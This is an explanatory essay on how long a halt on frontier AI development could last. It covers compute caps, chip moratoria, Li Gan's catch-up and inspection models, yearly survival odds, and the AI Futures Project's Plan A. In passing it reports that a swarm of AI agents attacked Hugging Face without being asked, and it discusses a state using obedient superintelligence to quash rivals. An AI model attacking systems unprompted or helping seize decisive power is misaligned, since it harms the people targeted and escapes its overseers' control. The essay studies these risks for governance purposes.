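# How long a halt on AI development enforced by the leading actor could hold

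## What a halt led by one actor means, and what would end it

A halt on AI development is an enforced stop to building AI systems more capable than existing ones. It differs from a slowdown, in which work continues more slowly, and from a delayed release, in which a company finishes a model but temporarily withholds it from customers. Most advocates of a halt fear that developers will reach superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work, before anyone knows how to control it. In 2023 thousands of scientists and business people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments for six months. The blogger Scott Alexander, who surveyed the ensuing argument in *Pause For Thought* (2023), reports that the organisers of a debate later that year could not find one participant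 to defend the letter's actual request. Six months was too short to change much, and rivals who ignored the pause would gain on those who kept it.

That second complaint is why many later proposals start with whoever is ahead. The leader is the company, state or coalition with the most capable AI, and the follower is its nearest rival. The lead is the number of months since the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is the number of months the follower needs to draw level once the leader has stopped, and it can be longer than the lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario where a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a halted leader, because most of the follower's early progress comes from picking up the leader's methods, and there is less left to pick up as the gap closes. So a leader can stop for some time and still be ahead, and it may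 be able to make others stop too.

### From chips to a finished model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such a model as a network of simple processing units, in which the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adapts the model to its uses, with less computing and more human labour. The result is a computer file containing the finished weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Running the model takes far less hardware than training it. According to Barnett (2026) in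 *The Closing Window*, training takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running the model takes a cluster of only a few.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to AI development: data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the computation used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The word can also mean the chips that do the work. Algorithms are the methods that turn data and compute into a capable model. As they improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability, and algorithmic efficiency measures this improvement. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a model that takes 9,000 chips to train today will take 1,000 in two years, for a run of the same length. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly fall ranging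 from threefold to sixtyfold.

An enforcer can control each ingredient to some extent, but the extent varies a great deal, and chips are the easiest to control. Sastry and colleagues point out that large clusters are easy to detect because they draw so much power, that owners can physically keep others away from hardware, that chips can be counted, and that a very small number of firms dominate the key steps in making them. Data comes largely from the open internet, so trying to control it is unlikely to achieve much. Algorithms are ideas, and an enforcer can control them only through the people who know them. Weights stay under control as long as their owner guards every copy. According to Barnett, the largest openly published models are about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

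### Who would do the stopping

The easiest halt to arrange is one a company imposes on itself, because it needs no statute or treaty. Alexander describes a carefully timed version, in which a leading developer keeps working until it is about to build something dangerous and then uses its lead for safety research. If the nearest rival is two years behind, the pause can last just under two years. However, the company may not know how close the danger is or how far behind its rival is. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that in November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Its smaller-scale research went on, so the delay fell well short of a halt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks voluntary steps are not enough and wants legal rules, according to UA.News'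 *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

A government that stops its own industry removes the problem of domestic rivals, because it can license training runs, inspect data centres and punish companies that carry on. But its authority ends at the border. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that the United States could gain around six months by pausing alone, until the nearest Chinese company caught up. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that favours a long halt, so they are sceptical of unilateral halts rather than of halts in general. Nora Belrose, who argued against pausing in the 2023 debate, expected the pausing country to lose ground, its developers to rent hardware abroad, and its least cautious researchers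 to join foreign laboratories, perhaps without leaving home.

A coalition of the states that host the chip designers, the chip factories and the makers of factory equipment can refuse hardware to anyone who does not accept inspection. MIRI's draft agreement would have the United States and China lead such a coalition, which would back its export controls with sanctions and, as a last resort, act to disrupt forbidden projects. A coalition counts as one leading actor only while its members act together. Each member has to believe that the others are not cheating, which is why such plans contain so many provisions for inspection.

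An actor could also use superior AI to stop everyone else. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, describes a scenario in which the US government races ahead in a national project, automates AI research, and builds superintelligence that does what its developers intend. This gives it a decisive military, economic or technological advantage, which it can use to quash competing projects and perhaps force other states into a regime of its own. In another version, the people running the project become alarmed at what they are building and turn to imposing a halt. MIRI's team does not endorse the plan and calls it extremely dangerous. Of the four kinds of enforcer, this one would face the weakest rivals, but it would first have to build, at speed, much of what a halt is supposed to prevent, and the outcome would then depend on its AI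 staying obedient.

### What a halt would forbid

Most proposals start by restricting large training runs, usually with a compute cap, which is a legal limit on the compute that may be used to train one model. MIRI's draft sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP, less than was used to train some models that were already public in 2025. To enforce a cap, officials gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. People can keep using the models they have, which makes a halt much easier to live with, but the cap has to take effect before anyone trains a model that is itself dangerous or can do AI research on its own. Once such a model exists, officials must also control the running of models, which can be done on clusters small enough to hide. Deleting the model would not settle the matter because, as Barnett notes, nobody knows how to prove to a rival state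 that no copy remains.

Research into better algorithms is the second candidate for prohibition. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that better methods would soon make any fixed threshold out of date, and they suggest that experts revise it regularly. Each time the threshold is lowered, inspectors have to cover smaller and more numerous clusters. If methods kept improving, a single consumer graphics card would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and Barnett expects control through compute to become infeasible at that point. He concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research for any restraint longer than a few months. Scher and colleagues want such limits, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They note that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have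 the skills to contribute, so interviews and whistleblowers might cover most of the field.

A halt can also forbid making more chips. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, outline a moratorium on chip production and claim it might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without control of existing chips or research. Chip factories are few, expensive and fragile, and a rival can verify from satellite images and electricity use that a factory has shut down. They add that one state might impose the moratorium alone as a last resort. They warn that timing matters, because they expected the world's AI compute to grow tenfold within two years and a hundredfold by 2030, and a moratorium leaves in place the chips that exist when it begins.

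If chip production continues during a ban on training, it creates a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that developers could use at once when the ban ends. Opponents of pausing emphasize this overhang. As Alexander explains their argument, one large jump would replace a series of small steps that each give engineers a chance to find faults. The overhang also affects how long a halt could hold, because it increases what a cheater could do with hidden or diverted hardware.

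A cap on training weakens as methods improve, unless research is also limited. A research ban alone leaves developers free to build bigger models with known methods. A chip moratorium stops growth in hardware but does not restrict existing hardware. How long a halt could hold therefore depends heavily on how much it forbids, and people who disagree about the duration may have different halts in mind.

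### Three ways a halt ends

The halt may fail because someone evades it. A state could run a covert AI programme, a group could split a forbidden training run across many small clusters that nobody monitors, or a company could find a model design that the legal definition doesn't cover. Officials may keep reporting full compliance for months after the halt has failed.

A rival that never accepted the halt may overtake the leader. The rival can keep working openly, and once it catches up and moves ahead, the leader is restraining only itself. A company or government acting alone is most exposed to this. A coalition that controls chips can delay it until outsiders learn to make good chips of their own.

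Those in charge may also lift the halt themselves. They might do so because the safety work has succeeded, in which case the halt has served its purpose, however short it was. For that, Scher and colleagues would want, among other things, a research field with years of solved problems behind it and a settled consensus that the methods work. They might instead lift it because an election brought in sceptics, a war began, or investors wanted their returns.

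These endings overlap in practice. Belrose predicted that pressure to lift a pause would grow as countries outside it closed the gap, so their progress would set a deadline for those inside. Scher and colleagues concede that their own treaty faces a similar problem, because leaders who suspect a covert project may start to weigh that risk against abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. In both cases, leaders would formally decide to lift the halt, but they would do so because they feared being overtaken or cheated. If enough people in power believe a secret project exists, a halt can fail even if there is no such project.

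### The arithmetic of lasting

Claims about how long a halt would last are easier to compare as yearly probabilities. The annual hazard, h, is the chance that a halt still in place at the start of a year ends during that year, for any reason. The chance that it survives the year is 1 − h, so if h is the same every year, the chance that a halt lasts n years is (1 − h)^n.

| Annual hazard | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 30 years |
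|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 2.3% | 89% | 79% | 63% | 50% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 21% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 4% |

If a halt has a 5% chance of ending in any given year, its chance of lasting twenty years is only 36%. For it to have an even chance of lasting thirty years, the hazard from all causes together would have to be about 2.3% a year.

Counting all causes together matters because several small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose that five independent forces threaten a halt, and that each has a 2% chance of ending it in any year. Any one of them alone would leave a 67% chance of the halt lasting twenty years. With all five, the chance of the halt ending in any year rises to about 9.6%, and the chance of it lasting twenty years drops to about 13%.

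In practice, the hazard will change from year to year. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months while both sides keep the pause, so a follower that breaks out in secret has more compute the longer it waits. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to under 6 months two years later, which leaves the other side less time to respond. The growth rate is an assumption of the model, but it is hard to dispute that catch-up time would fall during any halt that lets chips accumulate. If the hazard starts at 1% a year and doubles every five years, the halt has an 86% chance of lasting ten years, a 46% chance of lasting twenty and a 3% chance of lasting thirty, so surviving the first decade would be poor evidence that it would survive the third.

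Some hazards may instead fall over time, as inspectors gain experience and the public gets used to a ban. Matthew Barnett, a participant in the 2023 debate and not the author of *The Closing Window*, pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, including the ban on nuclear tests above ground and various bans on genetic engineering. He meant this as a warning against starting a pause at all. A halt's survival is also evidence that it is sturdy. Suppose an observer initially thinks a halt is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 1% chance of collapse each year, or flimsy, with a 10% chance. After ten years without collapse, the observer should put the chance that it is sturdy at about 72%.

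The assumption that the five forces are independent also fails. Barnett's *The Closing Window* charts how the ways of losing control over AI cause or worsen one another. If states refuse international inspection, restrictions on research may collapse. Progress on algorithms and on methods for training on scattered hardware may then resume, making every untracked chip more useful to a cheat. Because the failure of one safeguard makes other failures more likely, such links push the chance of a halt lasting twenty years below the example's 13%. Overlap between the forces would raise that chance. If all five only ever struck in the same bad years, such as during a war or a financial panic, the halt would face one 2% hazard instead of five, and the chance of it lasting twenty years would return to 67%. Nobody has the data to place a real halt between or beyond these figures, so the formula is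 better for checking whether a claimed duration is believable than for producing one.

Claims about how long a halt could hold range from around six months, if the United States pauses alone, to several decades or indefinitely. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a US–China agreement, involves roughly a decade of agreed restraint.

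## The view that a leader can hold on for months or a year or two

The shortest estimates are based on the size of the leader's lead. A leader six months ahead could halt for about six months before it had to resume work or let a rival overtake it. MIRI's guess that the United States could gain around six months by stopping alone is an estimate of this kind. People who hold this view don't consider whether a ban would survive five elections, because they expect it to end before then. They argue about how many months the leader has and what a careful developer could get done in that time.

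In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers used the time to make their models safer. He had seen little sense in the 2023 proposals for a pause, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones of that time. By September 2026 he thought they had plenty to study but little time. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, and he feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

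Amodei is asking for a slowdown rather than a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". But the US lead limits a slowdown just as it limits a halt. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as saying that pacing is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If the democracies slow down by more than that lead, Amodei expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead.

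### Spending the lead, or saving it

The leading developer has little lead time to use for a halt. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in a November essay that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. That is why he called Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model "very substantial".

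In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six weeks without pre-training postpone dangerous AI by only two or three days, because its other research carried on. He thinks the true figure is only slightly higher. He is more impressed by a second step, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable AI. If that rule held throughout the coming period of rapid progress, he expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants Congress to impose, would delay it by about two months. These are middle values from wide ranges, but they show that a leader can give up a lot of its lead for very little delay.

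Others think slowdowns on this scale are too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. Lifland believes that very low risk requires many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. He still wants the United States to use some of that lead to halt AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. He then wants it to try very hard for an international deal. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume, going as slowly as it could without losing. So he thinks a halt of some months is worthwhile even though it can't last, because governments could use the time to negotiate one that does. In a 2025 post,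 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorted plans A to D by how much delay would be available for safety work.

The other response to a short lead is to lengthen it. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to extend its lead over China "to buy more time to manage risks". Qian doubts that anyone would then use the time. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, none of them had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, drew the opposite conclusion to Amodei's from much the same figure. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". A government that reasons this way will not halt, however long its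 lead is.

### Why a six-month lead can last twelve months

A lead lasts longer than its nominal length if the follower has been relying on the leader. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has worked this out in the most explicit model of the question. In his model, the follower covers a fixed distance a each month through its own research. It also picks up methods from the leader, and this diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap G each month. The follower's speed is therefore a + δG.

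When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at that speed, fast at first and then more slowly. If the gap was G₀ on the day of the halt, then t months later it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower draws level when this reaches zero. Solving for t gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If u is 4, the follower gets four times as much progress from the leader as from its own research.

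To compare T with the lead, suppose that the follower was keeping pace before the halt. It was covering a + δG₀ a month, so a gap of G₀ amounted to a lead of G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead gives

T/lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

With almost no diffusion, the ratio is close to 1, and the lead lasts only about as long as it appears to. The ratio rises with u and reaches 2 when u is about 3.9, where diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. A six-month lead then lasts twelve months. The table applies the formula to that case, measuring the lead in months of progress at the pace both sides kept before the halt.

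| Months since the halt | Gap left | Follower's speed | Part of the speed due to diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months. The rest takes another six months, because by then the follower has to make most of the progress itself.

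The twelve months, however, is an input to Gan's model. He takes a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about twelve from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating American developers. He then calculates what share of the follower's progress must come from diffusion for both figures to be true. The share is 94% for a four-month lead, 80% for six months and 58% for eight. Nobody has measured this share. If it were only half, a follower six months behind would catch up in a little over eight months by the same formula.

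ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States, and 13 to 14 months behind if it had not been able to follow so closely. This gives some outside support to the view that Chinese developers owe much of their position to being close behind a leader. It can't confirm Gan's twelve months, because the second figure measures how far behind China would be, not how long it would take to catch up.

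Gan also fits a fuller version of the model, in which compute grows and better AI speeds up research, to the same twelve-month catch-up time. Diffusion then accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. In this version, halving the rate of diffusion, for instance through better security at the leading laboratories, raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Either change would usefully lengthen the time a leader could pause, but a government that hoped to turn a six-month lead into several years of safety work would need something much stronger.

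### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that keeps some research going can stay ahead for longer, and perhaps permanently. Suppose it advances at a steady speed v. The gap now grows by v each month and shrinks by a + δG, so it settles where the two balance, at

G = (v − a)/δ

The follower never overtakes if the leader's speed, v, is at least the speed the follower would manage without copying, a. The leader doesn't have to match the extra speed the follower gets from diffusion, because diffusion stops when there is nothing left to copy. If v is smaller than a, the follower eventually overtakes, provided both sides keep going for long enough.

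In the example above, the follower's own research runs at a fifth of the original pace, so the leader could cut its speed by almost four fifths and remain in front. But slowing down would leave it little time before the follower caught up if it later stopped altogether. At two fifths of its old speed, its lead would shrink towards a month and a half of progress, and the follower would need only about five months to catch up after a full stop, down from twelve.

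The fuller model allows an even greater slowdown. At full speed, Gan's leader puts half its compute into capabilities research, but it could keep its lead with 0.86%. If it puts in only 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The share needed is so low because Gan assumes that research speed rises only with the square root of compute, so a leader that cuts most of its research compute loses much less of its speed.

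Staying ahead is a poor measure of safety, so Gan adds risk to the model to estimate how much a delay would help. His scenario runs from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes the leader 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. Both numbers come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that protects every later AI system, and a year of it cuts later risk to about 36% of what it would have been.

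In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. If the leader halts for its full twelve months and does safety research throughout, the chance falls to 29%. Both figures assume that whichever country finishes first makes the other's programme harmless, and they strongly support Amodei's "extra year or two" only if that assumption holds. If both programmes instead run to completion, the leader's year reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. The value of the time therefore depends less on how long the leader can hold on than on what it can do about the follower afterwards. The model does not cover how the leader would make the follower's programme harmless.

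The timing of a slowdown also matters. One rule Gan tests makes researchers use an older model for some months, the same type of rule as Amodei's waiting period. For the leader alone, the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 68%. With a follower racing behind, it raises the global chance from 80% to 87%, because the leader slows most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and the follower catches up. This is one scenario with one length of lag, so it doesn't show that waiting periods are harmful in general, but a rule that looks prudent within one country may look different once there is a rival.

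### An agreement with a clock

If two countries halt together, the leader keeps its lead because neither is advancing, but they need a way to stop each other from cheating. Gan asks when a halt agreed between leader and follower would suit both, and for how long.

He gives each country four possible payoffs. If both keep the halt, each gets 2.5. If one secretly advances while the other keeps the halt, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If both race, each gets 1.0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries do better if they halt than if they race, but each is tempted to cheat, and without inspection both would race.

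Inspection changes this by giving the honest side a chance to find out in time. If it does, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets the 1.0 of a race instead of the 3.2 of a successful breakout. Restarting has to be a believable threat, and with these payoffs it is, since 1.0 is better than the 0.6 from continuing to wait. A country will then keep the halt as long as its chance of being found out is at least

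(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

The finding also has to come within the response window, which for a cheating follower is its catch-up time minus any delay in restarting. If monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m a month and the window is w months, the chance of a finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, m has to be at least 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the required rate of findings.

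But monitoring costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains from the agreement, which is 2.5 − 1.0, or 1.5. Gan sets each country's cost for m findings a month at 27m, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The agreement works only if deterrence takes less monitoring than that, which requires a window of at least 6.89 months.

The window starts at 12 months but shrinks as compute grows during the halt, which in Gan's model doubles research speed every year.

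| Month of the halt | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The last column drops below 1.0 at month 18.9, at which point both countries would rather race than pay for the inspectors. The leader's visible advantage is still the same as on the first day, so a government that watched only the capability gap would see no reason for the agreement to fail.

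How long the agreement holds depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, it holds through month 31.8, when so little of the planned 36-month halt remains that it would end before a cheat could catch up. At double the cost, neither country would sign. The last date also falls if the leader responds slowly, to month 14.8 if it needs one month to restart its programme and to month 10.9 if it needs two. The length of the takeoff hardly matters. Doubling it from 18 months to 36 moves the date from month 18.9 to 19.1.

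If the agreement also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader does, the halt becomes safer and each side has more to lose by cheating. In Gan's example, this moves the last date from month 18.9 to month 25.5, assuming that checking the safety work adds nothing to the cost of inspection. Any added cost reduces the gain, and an increase of about 27% eliminates it.

Inspectors in these figures catch only 32% of cheats, so the agreement holds only if governments weigh the odds and decide that cheating isn't worth it, as they do in the model. A government that misjudged the odds, or cared more about winning than Gan assumes, might well try to cheat and would probably succeed. Under Gan's formula, the parties would need 0.19 findings a month at the very start to hold a cheat's chance of success to 10%, more than three times what they are willing to pay for. Monitoring would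 have to cost less than a third of his figure before such an agreement could begin.

### Rivals that are closer together

Gan's follower has good access to the leader's ideas but does little research of its own, only as much as 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. A follower that did more of its own research would be harder to stay ahead of, because that research grows with the supply of chips and, unlike learning from the leader, doesn't slow as the gap closes.

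He tests this by keeping the six-month lag and making the follower more self-reliant. A follower that has as much compute as the leader and doesn't need diffusion catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and no agreement is possible at the standard cost. At half that cost, an agreement could start, but by the formula it would last only about five months.

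The present gap between the United States and China probably lies between these cases. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Under Gan's square-root rule, a sixteenth of the compute gives a quarter of the research speed, about double the 0.13 he assumes for his follower. In his closest case, a follower with 0.27 of the leader's speed catches up in 9.1 months, and the agreement lasts until month 8.0 rather than 18.9, less than half as long. The comparison is rough because it assumes that China would gather its scattered chips into one effort and use them as well as American developers do.

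When countries are exactly level, a cheat has no gap to close and any secret progress puts it ahead at once, so there is no window of the kind described so far. How long an agreement can last then depends on how large a lead would settle the contest. If six months' worth of full-speed progress is enough, Gan finds no workable agreement. If it takes twelve months' worth, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes eighteen, until month 22.8.

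The last date depends as much on how each country expects to fare in a race as on the countries' speeds. In the results so far, each expects an equal share of control if the agreement breaks down into a race. If the leader expected 55% and the follower 45%, the follower would have less to lose from a race and more reason to gamble, and the last date would fall to month 10.8. If the leader expected 60%, it would fall to month 2.9. This complicates any plan to widen the lead first and negotiate afterwards. A wider lead lengthens the window, but it also makes the follower less willing to cooperate if it improves the leader's prospects in a race. Gan's model doesn't connect the two effects, so it can't show which would be stronger.

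### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan says that his dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. He chose his values for survival and control without evidence, and the other national values and the monitoring cost are also illustrative. In his model, the window shrinks because compute grows, but the specific date of month 18.9 depends on setting the monitoring cost at 27, and nobody knows what monitoring would cost in those units.

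A halt of this kind also needs AI to be dangerous enough to be worth stopping, but not so dangerous that nobody dares to punish cheating. In the agreement game, a full race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe, while the same race in Gan's own scenario carries 80%. At 80%, the leader would at first find a race too dangerous to join even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to restart is empty and no amount of monitoring deters anyone. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement works from then until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the countries gain so little by halting that they stop paying for monitoring almost at once.

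A leader that is overtaken during a halt may still finish first, although the budget view assumes its time has run out once the follower draws level. Suppose that in Gan's scenario the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for the full 36 months. The follower passes the leader's frozen position after a year, but then it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed. When the leader restarts, it overtakes the follower and reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. If all that matters is who finishes first, a leader with such a large advantage in research could hold on for three years, triple its supposed budget. The twelve-month limit applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use its better AI to cripple the leader's programme before the restart. Governments might reasonably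 fear that, but the length of the lead doesn't show whether AI could do this in a conflict.

The window shrinks only because the follower's compute keeps growing. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the standard agreement would last until month 10.9. If compute stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time would stay at twelve months or a little more. The agreement holds as long as that time is above 6.89 months, so with Gan's other numbers nothing in the model would end it. A freeze on chips would prolong the agreement far more than cheaper inspectors or tighter secrecy, provided it covered hidden chips and nobody found a way to do more with the old ones. Plan A, from which Gan takes the idea of an inspected halt, would have the halt itself last five years, well beyond any of the dates he calculates with compute still growing.

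## The view that an agreed halt lasts about a decade

Some planners accept that a halt will eventually fail, and try to finish the safety work before it does. The most detailed such plan is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four colleagues published in July 2026. They expect superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing, and they describe how the United States and China could delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that they don't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down enough for the world to be ready.

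Plan A is a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but speaks only for himself, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the Americans in the scenario make only good decisions. Other governments pursue their own interests and try to thwart the United States when that suits them. The dates therefore show what a wise and determined American government might achieve. The authors have a separate, much less hopeful estimate of how long a real agreement would last.

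### Ten years of restraint, five of them a halt

In the scenario, a series of alarming AI models in the late 2020s convinces the US president that events are out of control, and that stopping alone would give China the advantage. The president proposes joint regulation and China accepts. The deal begins with a temporary shutdown, and by 2030 the inspectors have what they need. Companies then train stronger models under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. This slowdown takes up most of the decade. The long halt begins in 2035, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts and the two governments stop raising the ceiling, and it lasts until 2040.

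During the halt, researchers use these expert-level systems to work out how to make AI reliably do what people intend. Once they are very sure of the answer, governments give AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons and similar means of force, while people continue to make everyday policy. Development of superintelligence then restarts.

That handover is meant to solve the problem of making an agreement last. Alexander points out that it is people who break deals, cheat and start nuclear wars. He thinks delay becomes much less risky once trustworthy AI controls the weapons, and he would let the AI systems take until 2100 to prepare for superintelligence if they wanted to. The human agreement therefore has to hold for only about a decade, provided the AI is trustworthy when it takes over.

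### What keeps each side in

The two countries don't trust each other, so they would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side can audit. Sales records would help inspectors trace chips outside the largest data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, the proposal estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and the technology for monitoring what they are doing would take a year or two to prepare. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that governments needn't wait for new technology, because auditors could do the monitoring if they had comprehensive access to the major AI companies.

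Developers would also have to publish their training methods and model designs, though not their weights. A company that found a better method would gain little, because competitors could copy it. Publication would also let regulators in each country see what the other was allowing.

Unlike most proposals for restraint, Plan A lets both countries keep building large numbers of chips. It is meant to make progress come from chips, which inspectors can guard, rather than from ideas, which leak. But in Gan's model, growing compute shortens the response window and ends the agreement. In response, Plan A would put the new American data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and the new Chinese ones in Canada, next to the United States. Each country would be unable to defend its data centres there, but could wreck them before the other captured them. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change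 the ending* also describes kill switches controlled by the rival. If the deal collapsed, each side would fall back on a smaller reserve of chips, with the relative size of the two reserves reflecting the balance of power before the deal.

This would mean a large loss for any side that left, but each side would keep what it had learned. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader worried that the world would go from one company that might build superintelligence to dozens. If the agreement collapsed, the race that followed would involve less hardware, but the openness rules would have added competitors.

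Both countries also have positive reasons to stay in the agreement. China is behind, so an enforced tie is better for it than the defeat it would otherwise expect. AI would also keep making people richer. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe growth that roughly doubles the economy every year. But growth this fast can upset the balance of power. Alexander gives the example of an American economy growing at 150% a year and a Chinese one at 100%. After ten years the United States would be nine times bigger relative to China than at the start, and could crush it. The proposal would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor, though these zones could become another source of disputes.

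Persuading both governments to sign an agreement may be harder than persuading them to stay in it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the concessions most likely to attract Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are those Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. *AI 2040* presents its Plan A as plausible enough to aim for. Forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) gave a 17% chance by 2030 and a 36% chance by 2040 that both countries would be party to any treaty that controls or monitors AI development. Plan A would need a far more demanding treaty by about 2030.

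### An even chance of lasting ten years

In a supplement on the decline of the deal, one author gives an international slowdown roughly even odds of collapsing or seriously declining in its first ten years. If the risk is constant, the annual hazard is 6.7%. Another author estimates a roughly 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the other side to act. If the two risks are independent, the combined hazard is about 8.8% a year.

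| Risks counted | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown or serious decline | 71% | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| The same, plus a covert project | 63% | 40% | 16% | 6% |

On these figures, a deal that took effect in 2030 would have about an even chance of still working well in 2040, and covert projects would lower that chance. Plan A schedules its most important research for the second half of that decade, when there is a substantial chance that the deal has already ended. The figures are one team's judgement. They somewhat overstate the chance that a halt ends outright, because they count serious decline as well as collapse.

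Alexander's main evidence that deals decay comes from arms control. He notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, while START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for a few decades between them. The Belfer Center's *Post New START* (2026) reports that New START took effect in 2011 for ten years, with an option for one five-year extension, which the two presidents used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and rejected inspections, and the treaty expired in 2026 without a replacement.

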